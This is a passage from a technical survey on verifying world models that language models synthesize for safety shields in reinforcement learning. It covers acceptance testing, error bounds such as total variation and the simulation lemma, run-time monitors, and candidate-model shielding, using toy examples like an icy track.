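A program for a game with hidden information also needs a function that works out what a player can infer from past observations. A transition test never calls this function, so it can't reveal a mistake in it. Aguilar Martín illustrated this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the game's description left out that detail, the synthesized program still scored 100% on the transition test, but its observation function was right only 2% of the time.

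A separate test of the inference function can miss rare situations in the same way that a transition test can. To prove this, Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. They alternate for eight turns each. Every turn has one safe move, which depends on the mover's type and the turn number, and any other move loses at once. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, and if only one guesses correctly, that player wins.

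A single safe move reveals a player's type, so two players who reason correctly always guess right and draw. Two players who move at random both survive in only one of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 games on average. A test with 2,000 random games therefore has a 97% chance of never reaching the final round.

Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that was correct except in the final round, where it returned the opposite type. It passed the random test with no mismatches in 8,156 checks. A planner using this function lost all 1,200 games, while a planner using the correct function drew every game.

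He then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that used the true rules. That planner always survives to the final round, and this time the test found four mismatches and rejected the function. A deepest-first search found the same error after 17 states.

The search was quick because a wrong move in Beacon ends the game, so only one move per turn continues it. In a game with several safe moves per turn, the number of states could grow exponentially. Beacon is also an artificial game with a deliberately faulty handwritten function, so it shows that such errors can escape a test but not how often language models make them.

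### Programs that run but describe a different situation

Without an environment to sample, engineers may have to rely on checks of the program itself. Djaffal and colleagues compared three such checks. A mechanical audit tests for broken code, invalid actions and probabilities that don't sum to one. A structural comparison measures agreement with a handwritten reference model. A checklist tests for elements that the description requires or rules out.

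134 of 135 models of simple games passed the audit, but only 28 matched their reference exactly. The checklist passed all 135. Structural agreement averaged only 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score combines how much of the reference a model reproduces with how much of the model the reference supports.

In one game, the description explicitly ruled out additional bid amounts. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, added them anyway and produced a valid model with 101 states. Of the 107 models that did not match their reference exactly, 99 had a different number of final states. A program that ends a game too early can hide a danger.

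The structure could also change for no obvious reason. Djaffal and colleagues sent each of five language models the same prompt three times for each of nine games. All three answers matched the reference for only four of the 45 model-game pairs. In another experiment, adding a country's name to a description barely affected the checklist scores but lowered structural agreement for four of the five models. Each model answered each version of a description only once, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

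Some structural mismatches may be harmless differences in how the states are divided, and Djaffal and colleagues did not test whether the mismatches led to worse plans or missed dangers. Their results are good evidence that a mechanical audit can't establish faithfulness, but don't show how often unsafe errors occur.

### From lost games to failed shields

Aguilar Martín's two papers are single-author preprints that use small test problems he built or adapted. They measure lost games and lost reward, not accidents, and neither includes a shield. Applying their results to shields is therefore an inference, although there are good reasons to make it.

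The formula for missed events doesn't depend on what the program is for. If 100 random runs miss the ice, the planner and the shield both use a program without ice. Trained agents and planners tend to concentrate on states that random tests rarely visit, because distant rewards usually require long, purposeful sequences of actions that random actions seldom produce. In the simple case of the track, the inspection policy crosses the ice on every run, while a random run has a 1 in 81 chance of crossing it.

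The shield also creates a selection effect, because it blocks the dangerous routes that appear in the program, so any accident that still happens must involve something the program gets wrong. With the defective program, the shield stops the robot from moving right in cell 4, where the program is correct, but permits the same move in cell 3, where the program is wrong. A program that is right about 99% of dangerous states could still leave the agent fully exposed to the danger in the other 1%.

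Invented rules can be harmful too. Suppose a program contains an imaginary wall just before the drop, like the second stop in some of the pendulum programs. A shield built from that program would let the robot push towards the drop, because in the program the wall always stops it. Extra structure that appears to protect the agent is as dangerous as a missing hazard, although the earlier sections treated extra structure mainly as a source of false alarms.

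The comparison with planners only partly applies to an agent that learns from the true environment. The cart's planner drove into the wall because its program predicted a reward on the other side. A learning agent has no such incentive, and if falling reduces its reward, it may learn to avoid the ice after a few falls. Early in training, it also behaves much like a random tester, so a random test represents it fairly well. The test becomes less representative as the agent improves. An agent that plans with the same program its shield uses can be misled from the start, as the cart's planner was.

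Missing a rule may be tolerable on average when it lowers a game-playing planner's performance by 9 percentage points. But for a robot near a drop, one visit to the wrong state can cause a fall, so a shield needs a much lower chance of missing a rule than a game player does.

### Choosing the test runs

The simplest improvement is to finalize the program before drawing a new sample to test it. If the program fails and goes back for repair, that sample becomes training data. If a loop draws a new sample after every failure and stops at the first pass, every round is another chance to miss the event. In the board-game experiments, a sample of 120 games missed the rule 4.6% of the time, but at least one of seven such samples would miss it 28% of the time. On the track, with 100 short runs per sample, the corresponding figure is 91%.

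A stricter tolerance doesn't help a test find missing rules. In the control experiments, Aguilar Martín varied the tolerance from a billionth to 0.3, and the test found the missing walls and patches equally often at every setting. The tolerance mattered only for small errors spread over many states, such as a slightly wrong drag coefficient. Whether a test finds a missing wall depends on how many runs reach it.

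Some of the runs should therefore come from a policy that pursues the task, and it matters which program was used to plan that policy. In Beacon, a planner with the true rules exposed the error in one game. But in the cart task, the planner with the true equations never touched the wall in 20 episodes at any position, because it went left to collect the small reward, so its runs would not have exposed the missing wall. The planner with the wall-free program hit the wall every time, so a single run of its plan would have exposed the omission.

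A good test would probably combine random runs, runs by a trusted planner and runs by a planner that uses the program under test. The last group shows what happens when a planner acts on the program's mistakes. The other runs are still needed because a planner that uses the program may avoid states where the program wrongly predicts danger, leaving those errors untested. For a shield, the most relevant runs come from the agent that will operate behind it, and the testers should repeat them after the agent is trained further.

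If a trusted simulator exists, testers can also search for disagreements between it and the program instead of waiting for one to appear during a run. For a small environment, they can compare every reachable state, as in the tic-tac-toe check, and a pass then proves that the program matches the simulator.

Without a simulator, the runs that reveal a hazard can cause harm. The testers then need a safe copy of the real setting, such as the padded track described earlier, or must ask someone who knows the floor and add the ice to the written rules before synthesis.

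## How much of a safety guarantee survives model error

A synthesized world model can pass its acceptance test and still be wrong somewhere. How much of a proof or shield built from it holds in the true environment depends on what an engineer can assume about the error. If the model includes everything that can happen, the guarantee holds in full. Under weaker assumptions, only part of the guarantee holds, and that part usually shrinks with every step.

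### Models that leave nothing out

Let F(*s*, *a*) be the set of possible next states that the model predicts for action *a* in state *s*. The model is an over-approximation if this set always contains the real next state. With such a model, a shield that permits an action only if all of F(*s*, *a*) lies in the safe region keeps the agent in that region at every step, so the guarantee doesn't weaken over time.

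The proof uses the model only for actions that the shield permits in the safe region, so errors elsewhere, such as mispredicting a move that the shield blocks, don't affect the guarantee. The defective track program fails because its shield permits "right" in cell 3, the one move the program mispredicts.

Wang and Zhu prove a version of this result for VELM, with the verified reachable sets in place of the safe region. Their printed algorithm has a small gap. When VELM overrides the neural policy, it uses the linear controller's action for the latest set that contains the current state, but the controller has no action for the last set. The current state could easily be in the last set in the speed-limit example, where all the sets after the start are identical. VELM can avoid the problem by searching only the sets up to the current time step.

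### A small chance of leaving the predicted set

In a noisy environment, a model may miss rare outcomes. Suppose that in every state and for every action, the real next state falls outside F(*s*, *a*) with probability at most δ. Then:

```
P(safe for t steps) ≥ (1 - δ)^t
```

The agent stays in the safe region as long as every next state is in the predicted set. Each next state is in that set with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever happened before, so the agent stays safe for *t* steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. The errors don't have to be independent, because the error probability is at most δ in every state.

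The table shows the guaranteed probability of safety:

| δ | 5 steps | 200 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.1% | 13.4% | below 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 81.9% | below 0.1% |
| 0.00005 | 99.98% | 99.0% | 60.7% |
| 0.000001 | above 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.0% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time in every state guarantees only an 82% probability of safety over 200 steps. To guarantee 99%, the error probability per step, δ, has to be about 0.00005, or one error in 20,000 steps. The true probability of safety may be much higher, because the bound counts every unpredicted outcome as an accident.

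Anderson and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for SPICE that covers only its short look-ahead, and Wang and Zhu prove one for VELM that covers the whole task.

### Testing the assumptions behind SPICE and VELM

Both theorems need the limit δ to hold in every state. In a deterministic environment, an action has only one outcome, so the probability that it falls outside the predicted set is either 0 or 1. If the model omits a single wall, that probability is 1 for some state and action, and neither theorem guarantees anything. A δ of 0.001 can describe rare random disturbances, but not a model that is wrong in 0.1% of states.

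VELM sets its error margin to the largest error on the recorded transitions. Wang and Zhu state that with enough data the model is close to the environment in every state with high probability, but they don't prove it. The recorded errors alone can't establish this, because the model's error could be any size in a state no run has visited.

A smoothness assumption would close this gap. Suppose the environment and the formula both have Lipschitz constant L, and every possible state and action lies within a distance *d* of a recorded one. The error is then at most the largest recorded error plus 2L*d*. With L = 2, *d* = 0.05 and a largest recorded error of 0.01, the margin would have to be 0.21, 21 times what VELM would use. Covering the space also takes a lot of data. CartPole has four state variables and one action. If each ranges from 0 to 1 and distance means the largest difference in any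 variable, keeping *d* at 0.05 would take ten values of each, or 100,000 transitions. The smoothness assumption also fails where the dynamics change abruptly, such as at the edge of a patch of ice.

An engineer can also settle for a guarantee about runs instead of states. If a shielded agent does 100 fresh runs, the chance that the first 99 stay within the margin and the last one doesn't is at most 1%, because a single failure among the 100 runs is equally likely to occur in any of them. This argument requires no assumption about unvisited states, but the runs must be independent and the agent, model and shield must stay the same, so it no longer applies once the agent trains further.

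SPICE also needs a condition called *realizable safety*, which Anderson and colleagues state only in their appendix. It requires that there be some sequence of actions along which the shield's inequalities always have a solution. The theorem in the main text asks only for a safe starting state, which isn't enough, because a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall is still in a safe state but can't avoid crashing.

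Even the appendix condition seems too weak. It requires only that a suitable sequence exists, but the shield picks the permitted action closest to the agent's proposal, which may not follow that sequence. The proof holds only if the inequalities have a solution in every state the agent reaches. If they have none, SPICE switches to a backup controller that the theorem doesn't cover. VELM avoids this problem because its verified linear controller supplies an action at every step of the task.

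Both papers also print a formula for the largest δ that meets a safety target, and neither formula follows from the theorems. If τ is the accident probability that the designers accept, the formulas are:

```
SPICE, as printed:           δ < 1 - (1 - τ) / exp(H - 1)
VELM, as printed:            δ < 1 - (1 - τ) / exp(H)
required by the theorems:    δ ≤ 1 - (1 - τ)^(1/t)
```

For a tolerance of 1% over five steps, the printed SPICE formula allows a δ of up to 0.98, but the theorem requires a δ of at most about 0.002. With a δ of 0.98, the guaranteed probability of safety would be only a few in a billion. Both printed formulas also allow larger errors for longer horizons, when longer horizons actually require smaller errors. In each formula, the fraction may be a misprint of exp(ln(1 − τ)/*t*), which equals (1 − τ)^(1/*t*) and would make the formula correct. Neither safety proof uses these formulas,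 but an engineer who took an accuracy target from them would have no meaningful guarantee.

### Errors in the probabilities

Some models predict probabilities instead of a set of outcomes. A common measure of their error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model puts the chance of slipping at 1% and the true chance is 10%, the distance is 0.09.

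Suppose the distance is at most ε in every state and for every permitted action. If the same policy runs in the model and in the environment, the two probabilities of an accident within H steps satisfy:

```
|risk in environment - risk in model| ≤ 1 - (1 - ε)^H ≤ H·ε
```

To prove this, we run both systems side by side from the same state. Their next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can draw the two next states so that they are equal with at least that probability. After H steps, the runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. An accident in one run is also an accident in the other unless the runs have separated, so the accident probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

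With ε = 0.001 and H = 200, the risk can change by up to 18 percentage points, or 20 by the simpler bound Hε. If a model checker computes a risk of 1%, the true risk could be as high as 19%. For a deterministic program, ε is the largest probability that the real next state differs from the predicted one, so this bound agrees with the one for predicted sets.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the overlap between distributions to tighten the *simulation lemma*, a standard bound on how much a policy's total reward can differ between a model and the environment. The usual proof adds the full error at every step, even after the total probability exceeds 1. With an error of ε = 0.01 per step over H = 200 steps, for example, Hε is 2, which is useless as a bound on a probability, while the tighter expression gives 0.87.

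Lobel and Parr's main theorem concerns discounted reward, but it also applies to accident risk in a task of random length. Suppose the task has a 1% chance of ending at each step and ε is 0.01. Under the older bound, the risk can change by up to 99 percentage points, and under the new one by up to about 50. They give an example that reaches their bound exactly, so it can't be tightened without further assumptions.

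#### Shields that estimate risk by simulation

A shield can also use a model to simulate many futures and count how many end in an accident. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) gives a guarantee for this method that allows half of the total error for the model and half for sampling. If the shield looks 20 steps ahead and its risk estimate may be off by 5 percentage points, the model's total variation distance from the true dynamics must be at most 0.00125 in every state, and about 2,950 simulated runs give 95% confidence. Running more simulations reduces the sampling error but not the model error.

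Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition on the model "quite strong" and say that it may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space. They suggest that accuracy in safety-relevant states may be enough. Their theorem measures model error by Kullback-Leibler divergence and converts it into total variation. An earlier account of the method, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), states the condition directly in total variation, requiring an error of at most ε/*n* per step for an *n*-step guarantee.

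One step in the 2024 proof doesn't work in general, because it compares the average time that the model and the environment spend in each state, which doesn't determine the accident risk. Suppose one system has a 50% chance of being unsafe at both of two steps and is otherwise safe at both. Another is always unsafe at exactly one of the two steps, with equal chances for each. Both spend half their time in unsafe states on average, but their accident probabilities are 50% and 100%. The theorem still holds, because the side-by-side argument gives the required bound.

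The agent and its shield together act as one policy, so the bound also applies to the shielded agent. If designers accept a 5% risk over 100 steps, they could build the shield to allow a 4% risk in the model and reserve one percentage point for model error. The model's error must then be at most 0.0001 per step. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a condition of the same form for a shield that uses an estimated model. Its method also divides the accepted risk among the steps of an episode, for example equally.

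#### Near misses in continuous systems

Total variation is a poor measure of error for a formula that predicts one exact position. If the formula predicts 0.950 and the robot arrives at 0.951, the two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the robot had fallen. Margins such as VELM's avoid this by accepting any position close enough to the prediction.

The Wasserstein distance also treats nearly correct predictions as smaller errors, because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for transferring policies from simulation to reality, uses it to bound the gap between simulated and real dynamics. The main term in the bound is the spread among simulated transitions, and another term covers mismatch that no simulation removes. If none of the simulations included ice, their predictions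 for cell 3 would agree, so the spread would not reveal the danger. The mismatch term would have to cover it, and an engineer would need another way to determine the size of that term.

### Running without a time limit

The example with which Lobel and Parr show that their bound is exact has two states. In one system, each state leads only to itself. In the other, the first state also leads to the second with a small probability at every step. Suppose the second state is an accident, the model leaves out this transition, and its real probability is one in a million. The risk in the model is zero, while the real risk after *t* steps is:

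```
1 - (1 - 0.000001)^t
```

This is 0.02% after 200 steps and 63% after a million, and it approaches 100% as the system keeps running. A robot that takes ten steps per second reaches a million steps in about 28 hours.

For a system with no planned end, the model's most important property is therefore whether it includes every possible transition. An over-approximation would include the rare accident. A safety check would then find no safe region, because the only action in the first state can lead to the accident. That result would be correct for a system that runs forever, but designers might accept the risk for a mission of 200 steps.

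### Average accuracy

The defective program correctly predicts that nothing leaves the drop. In the other five cells, it is correct for 14 of the 15 pairs of cell and action. It also correctly predicts about 99.7% of the steps in the random test described earlier. But its error for "right" in cell 3 is 1, the largest possible, so the worst-case bounds guarantee nothing.

A better average weights each error by how often the policy encounters it. If ε(*s*, *a*) is the total variation distance for one state and action, the side-by-side argument gives:

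```
|risk in environment - risk in model| ≤ Σ E[ε(s_t, a_t)]      (sum over H steps)
```

Here E is the average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. The sum is an upper limit on the chance that the two runs separate. A robot that takes four random actions has a 1 in 81 chance of moving right from cell 3, so the bound is 1/81, or 1.2%. This is exactly the difference in risk, because the model predicts no falls within four steps. Under the policy "go right to cell 4, then wait", the robot always moves right from cell 3, so the bound is 1, and the risk changes from 0 to 1.

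*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) prove versions of the simulation lemma with this kind of weighting. The 2026 paper cites Lobel and Parr's result as evidence that further analysis can improve the guarantees only a little, so larger improvements must come from how the model learns. A learning procedure could, for example, concentrate on reducing the errors that matter to the policy.

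An engineer can also use the weighted bound to decide what to test. In the defective program, the inspection policy uses only five of the 15 pairs: "right" in cells 0 to 3 and "wait" in cell 4. Testing these five would expose the error. But a shield must work for every policy the agent might learn, so an average for one policy isn't enough. As the acceptance-test calculations showed, a policy can follow a given four-step route up to 81 times as often as a random robot does. Multiplying the random robot's 1/81 by 81 gives a limit of 1, which provides no protection.

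An average model error also becomes outdated as the policy changes. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) uses an expected total variation distance to bound the safety of the final learned policy. According to the paper, the bound may not hold during learning, because the model and the environment may still differ too much.

### The price of an error margin

An engineer who doesn't trust the track program could let "right" move the robot either one or two cells in the model. This covers the slide from cell 3 even if the engineer doesn't know about the ice. The shield now keeps the robot safe by blocking "right" in cell 3, because one possible outcome is the drop. On the icy track, this shield is the same as the one from the correct program. On a track without ice, the shield would still block the move, and the robot could never reach cell 4 to inspect the edge.

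The table shows where each action remains available as the margin grows:

| Model | Left | Wait | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective program, no margin | 0–4 | 0–4 | 0–3 |
| "Right" moves one or two cells | 0–4 | 0–4 | 0–2 |
| Any action may be off by one cell | 0–4 | 0–3 | 0–2 |
| Any action may be off by two cells | none | none | none |

With a margin of two cells for every action, the safe region disappears. The robot can retreat only one cell per step, so an error of two cells could carry it towards the drop even while it moves left. The algorithm removes cell 4, then cell 3, and so on until no cell remains. A margin that applies to every action therefore can't be larger than the distance the robot can retreat in one step.

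More frequent interventions can also reduce the reward the agent learns to obtain. Wang and Zhu, like Anderson and colleagues, bound the average reward lost during training by a sum of several terms, including one that grows with the share of actions the shield changes and another that grows with the difference between the model and the environment. A wider margin increases the first of these, because the shield intervenes more often, without reducing the second. The formulas omit constant factors, so an engineer can't use them to calculate how much reward the agent would lose with a particular margin.

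A margin can be narrower where tests support the model's prediction. On the track, an engineer could allow the extra cell only for untested moves. If the robot had safely moved right from cells 0, 1 and 2 but had never tried it from cell 3, the model would keep its single prediction for those three cells and allow a slide only from cell 3. This works only if the floor is deterministic, so that one safe crossing rules out a later slip.

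### Adding the errors of two approximations

When an engineer distils a neural world model into a program, the network may misdescribe the environment and the program may misdescribe the network. The triangle inequality limits the combined error:

```
error(environment, program) ≤ error(environment, network) + error(network, program)
```

If the network's error relative to the real environment and the program's error relative to the network are each at most 0.0005 in total variation for every state and action, the combined error is at most 0.001. The accident risk over 200 steps can then change by up to 18 percentage points. Errors in predicted position add in the same way. If the network's prediction is always within 0.02 of the real position and the program's is always within 0.01 of the network's, the program needs a margin of 0.03.

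The two errors can be added only if they use the same measure and that measure satisfies the triangle inequality. The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't, so an engineer has to convert it to one that does, such as total variation, before adding. Both errors must also cover the same states and actions. A test on recorded transitions gives the network's average error on ordinary behaviour, while a test on artificial queries gives the program's average error on different states and actions. The sum of these averages is not a reliable estimate of the total error on either set.

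If the network does not account for the ice, a program that copies the network exactly adds no error, but the combined error is still 1. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so the program's actual error could be lower if it happens to correct one of the network's mistakes. Finding out would require testing the program directly against the environment.

SPICE also approximates in two stages, because its linear formula describes the fitted model, not the environment. Anderson and colleagues use ε for the margin in both stages. As they describe it, the formula's margin covers only the fitted model's prediction, but the proof holds only if the margin also covers the real next state.

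Suppose a car has a speed limit of 1 and the formula predicts 0.98 with a margin of 0.01. The shield accepts the action because it calculates a maximum speed of 0.99. But if the fitted model predicts 0.99 and is 0.02 too low, the real speed is 1.01. If the shield had added both margins to the formula's prediction, it would have calculated a maximum of 1.01 and blocked the action. VELM avoids this particular problem by comparing its formula directly with recorded transitions.

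### Errors outside the transition model

Every bound so far assumes that the shield knows the current state. A sensor that reads cell 2 when the robot is in cell 3 would defeat even a shield built from a perfect model. If the sensor is wrong with probability at most η at each step, whatever has happened before, this error adds to the model's:

```
P(safe for t steps) ≥ (1 - δ - η)^t
```

A perfect model with a sensor that is wrong once in 1,000 steps therefore gives the same 82% guarantee over 200 steps as a model with δ = 0.001 and a perfect sensor. If the sensor is never off by more than one cell, the shield can instead permit only actions that are safe in every cell consistent with the reading. It would then allow "right" only at readings of 0 or 1, because a reading of 2 could mean the robot is in cell 3.

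Many agents see only part of the state. The neural model that Goodall and Belardinelli used in 2024 works from camera images and keeps a learned summary of past observations and actions. They prove that the error in predicting the hidden state is no greater than the error in predicting this summary, provided the summary contains everything the history reveals about the hidden state. If slipping depended on how often the robot had crossed cell 3 and the summary left out that number, the model could predict the summaries perfectly and still fail to predict the fall.

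The model can also omit a variable, such as temperature. Suppose the track freezes on one day in 100, and on those days every crossing of cell 3 ends in a fall. Recordings of one crossing per day would give a fall rate of about 1%. A shield that allows up to a 2% risk per action would permit the crossing every day, even when a fall is certain. The 1% is correct as an average over days, but the bounds require the model to be accurate in every state, and the full state includes the temperature. The engineer can add temperature to the state, or treat a fall as always possible and block the crossing.

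Finally, the definition of "unsafe" may be wrong. Suppose the track has no ice, but the robot carries a heavy camera that makes it tip over the edge from cell 4. The engineer has marked only cell 5 as unsafe, so waiting in cell 4 passes the model check. Even if every predicted movement between cells is correct, the proof covers only the property the engineer wrote down.

Some systems also learn the definition of an unsafe state. In the 2024 method, a neural network predicts whether each simulated state breaks a safety rule. If the network fails to detect a collision, the shield counts that run as safe, even if the model predicted the movement accurately. The theorem about transition errors doesn't cover this network's errors, so a complete guarantee would also need a bound on how often the network misses an unsafe state.

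## Detecting and repairing model errors during operation

Every bound on a shield's reliability needs a limit on the model's error, and engineers can rarely establish one before the agent starts work. Once the agent is operating, though, each step tests the model again. A *run-time monitor* computes the set of next states that the model allows, observes the real next state, and raises an alarm if it lies outside the set:

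```python
def monitored_step(env, state, action, outcomes):
    possible = outcomes(state, action)     # what the model allows
    new_state = env.step(action)           # what really happens
    return new_state, new_state not in possible
```

If the sensors are right, an alarm proves that the model omits something the environment can do, but a run without alarms shows only that the model allowed the transitions in that run. A very vague model rarely raises an alarm because its predicted set includes almost any next state.

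*OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 games that makes this comparison at every step of a plan. Each plan then either reaches the reward or yields evidence against the program that produced it. Robots can use the same idea with neural world models, and the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several such monitors. One, Check-VLA, checks the robot's actions against a separately trained world model with fixed parameters. Keeping the parameters fixed helps because a model that keeps adapting to recent observations could gradually learn to predict faulty behaviour as normal.

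Randomness makes monitoring harder. Suppose the program gives the robot a 10% chance of slipping back one cell, and the robot slips on three of its first five moves. The monitor raises no alarm because the program allows both outcomes, even though the program implies a probability of less than 1% for three or more slips in five moves. To catch wrong probabilities, the monitor has to count outcomes over many steps. Over a long run, at least one rare but harmless outcome is also likely to fall outside the predicted set and trigger a false alarm, so stopping the agent at every alarm may be impractical.

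### When the first alarm is the accident

The monitor detects the error too late to save the robot on the icy track. The defective program's first wrong prediction is for the slide, and by the time the monitor can compare that prediction with the robot's real position, the robot is already in the drop.

If cell 1 were also icy, the robot would slide from cell 1 to cell 3, and the monitor would raise the alarm while the robot could still wait safely. A monitor prevents an accident only if the model's error first appears in a harmless transition and the agent still has a safe action afterwards.

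Errors that grow gradually often give a warning. For example, a car with worn brakes slows down less than predicted every time it brakes, even far from any obstacle. A missing `if` statement in the model may give no warning.

### Responding to an alarm

The quickest response to a detected model error is to switch to a fallback, a simple controller that stops the agent or steers it to a safe place. This requires no change to the model, but the fallback has to work from the state the agent has reached. If its safety proof relies on the model that just failed, the proof may no longer apply. For instance, a braking controller verified for dry asphalt may not stop the car in time if ice caused the alarm.

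Another quick response is to widen the error margin. The engineer must then recompute the safe region and check that it still contains the agent's current state. The wider margin may leave no safe region at all, as happened on the track with a two-cell margin.

Synthesizing a new program takes longer and requires more checks. *PatchWorld* (2026) gives the language model the current program, a diagnosis and up to 16 failed predictions, each with the input, the expected output and the actual output. The system accepts a new version only if it does better on a wider set of recorded transitions, which prevents a patch from passing by fixing the 16 examples while making the rest worse. Overall improvement is a weak condition for safety, however, because a version that corrects five harmless predictions and breaks one near a drop could still score higher. A safety engineer should also require that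 no correct prediction near a hazard becomes wrong.

The transition that caused the alarm is now training data, so the repaired program needs a fresh acceptance sample. The model checker must then run again, because a proof about the old program does not apply to the new one. If the new program passes, the engineer computes a new shield from it and checks that the agent's current state lies in the new safe region. The policy may also need more training. If it learned to rely on an action that the new shield blocks, it may stay safe but no longer finish its task.

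### VELM refits after a surprise

VELM, by Wang and Zhu, automates part of this cycle. After the agent collects new trajectories, VELM checks whether every observed next state lies in the predicted range. It keeps its formulas if they all do; otherwise, it runs symbolic regression again on all the data and sets a new margin.

The check runs on trajectories that the agent has already collected, so it can't catch errors as they happen. If a prediction fails mid-run, the shield keeps using the refuted formulas until the run ends. The fallback, VELM's linear controller, may also be unreliable then, because it is verified only inside sets that the same formulas produced. If the system leaves all of those sets and the neural policy's proposed action doesn't lead back into one, the printed algorithm specifies no action. The safety proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the predictions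 hold.

The rule can also leave a poor model in place. In the continuous version of the track, one slide on the ice could widen the margin to 0.5. An error of up to 0.5 anywhere on the track would then not trigger a refit, even on dry floor, where the formula should be nearly exact.

### Keeping several candidate models

An engineer who thinks the model may be wrong can give the agent several candidate models before it starts. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that takes only actions that are safe under all remaining candidates. The agent discards a candidate whenever an observation contradicts it, which may make more actions available.

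Each candidate contains differential equations for the environment, a control program, a safety property, and a proof that the control program maintains the property. A tool called ModelPlex derives two monitors from each candidate. The controller monitor checks whether an action is one that the verified control program permits. The model monitor checks whether an observed transition fits the equations. One step of the method then amounts to:

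```python
models = {m for m in models if m.fits(old_state, action, state)}
safe_actions = {a for a in actions
                if all(m.permits(state, a) for m in models)}
action = choose(safe_actions)              # left to the learning algorithm
```

Suppose the track robot has five candidates: a dry track, and tracks with a single icy cell at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Ice makes a robot that moves right travel two cells. On the true track, where only cell 3 is icy, the robot learns the following:

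| Move | Real next cell | Candidate ruled out | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from 0 | 1 | Ice in 0 | Dry, ice in 1, ice in 2, ice in 3 |
| Right from 1 | 2 | Ice in 1 | Dry, ice in 2, ice in 3 |
| Right from 2 | 3 | Ice in 2 | Dry, ice in 3 |

In cell 3, the dry candidate permits "right", but the candidate with ice in cell 3 predicts a fall. The robot therefore doesn't move right, and this time it avoids the fall without having to experience it first.

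On a completely dry track, the robot would stop in cell 3 too. Only the forbidden move could distinguish the last two candidates, so the robot would never find out that the move is safe. Fulton and Platzer also describe an active version that favours actions for which the candidates predict different outcomes. They prove that it eventually eliminates a wrong candidate if, in every state, some action is safe under all the candidates and would expose the wrong one. Cell 3 doesn't meet this condition.

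Cars offer more opportunities for harmless experiments. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop, and one that can brake at 8 needs 25. If either limit might apply, the car has to keep 50 metres from an obstacle. If it once brakes at 8 on an empty road, it can rule out the lower limit and halve the distance.

#### An accurate candidate

The safety theorem assumes that at least one of the initial candidates is accurate, meaning that it allows every transition the environment can make when the agent follows that candidate's control program. An accurate candidate may also allow transitions that never happen, so it only needs to over-approximate the environment for the actions that program takes. The agent never discards an accurate candidate, and its actions are always safe according to that candidate.

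If the list contains no accurate candidate, observations can make the agent less cautious than it should be. Suppose cells 1 and 3 are both icy, but the robot has the same five candidates. It moves right from cell 0 to cell 1, then slides to cell 3. Only "ice in 1" predicted that slide, so the robot discards the rest. The remaining candidate has no ice in cell 3 and therefore permits the fatal move. Covering every combination of ice in those four cells would take 16 candidates.

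If an observation contradicts every candidate model, the published algorithm permits every action, because any action counts as "safe under every remaining model" when no models remain. The theorem assumes this never happens, but an implementation should stop the agent if it does. The method also requires that at least one action always be safe under all the remaining candidates. Two pessimistic candidates that block different actions could leave the agent with no permitted action.

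A language model could write the candidate world models as programs, and the method would not depend on which one was right. But the programs could all omit the same rule, so an engineer would have to add pessimistic versions, such as one with ice in every untested cell.

#### Updating a model together with its proof

Fulton and Platzer generate candidate models through *verification-preserving model updates*, which change a model and its safety proof together. One update adds a disturbance to the equations, tightens the conditions under which the controller may act, and adjusts the proof to match. Others replace an unknown parameter with a measured value or turn a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. Another needs no initial model and searches for linear equations that fit recorded data, then constructs a controller and a proof.

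The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the resulting proofs, which establish that the controller is safe in the updated model. How well that model matches the real system still depends on data and the engineer's judgement. The model can be updated during operation, but Fulton and Platzer recommend making updates beforehand because of the computing time they require. At run time, the agent mostly discards candidate models.

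*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* extends the idea from a list of models to families of models with adjustable bounds. Engineers prove safety in advance for all permitted values of the bounds, and the agent narrows the bounds as it collects observations. This method resembles the adaptive probabilistic shields described earlier, except that the bounds can apply to unknown functions in the equations of motion.

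#### Experiments with simulated cars

In the main experiment, one car follows another, and an unknown factor multiplies the effect of the following car's acceleration. The factor changes between episodes but stays constant within each one. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, the method had no safety violations. Justified Speculative Control, an earlier method that Fulton helped develop, had 204 more crashes and earned less reward.

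In a second experiment, a car drives through an intersection shared with another car, then past a pedestrian who may step onto a crosswalk. The agent restores the full list of candidates when it moves from one part of the task to the next. This is safe only if every state in which the first part can end is a safe starting state for the second.

Both experiments are simulations that satisfy the theorem's assumption, so they don't test what happens when every candidate is wrong. The researchers also translated the monitors into Python by hand, which could introduce errors that the proofs don't cover. They point to a verified compiler that would remove this step.

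### Avoiding places where predictions failed

An agent can also respond to a failed prediction without repairing the model. Aguilar Martín gives the planner from his cart experiments a list of places to avoid. When a prediction fails, the planner puts a "fence" at the position the program wrongly predicted for the cart. For example, if the program predicts that the cart will reach position 8.3 but a wall stops it at 8, the fence goes at 8.3.

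From then on, the planner ends any simulated route that comes too close to a fence. It counts only the reward earned up to that point, so an imaginary reward behind the wall no longer attracts the cart. The fence marks a place that the real cart can't reach, so it doesn't block any real route. As long as no prediction fails, the planner behaves exactly as before.

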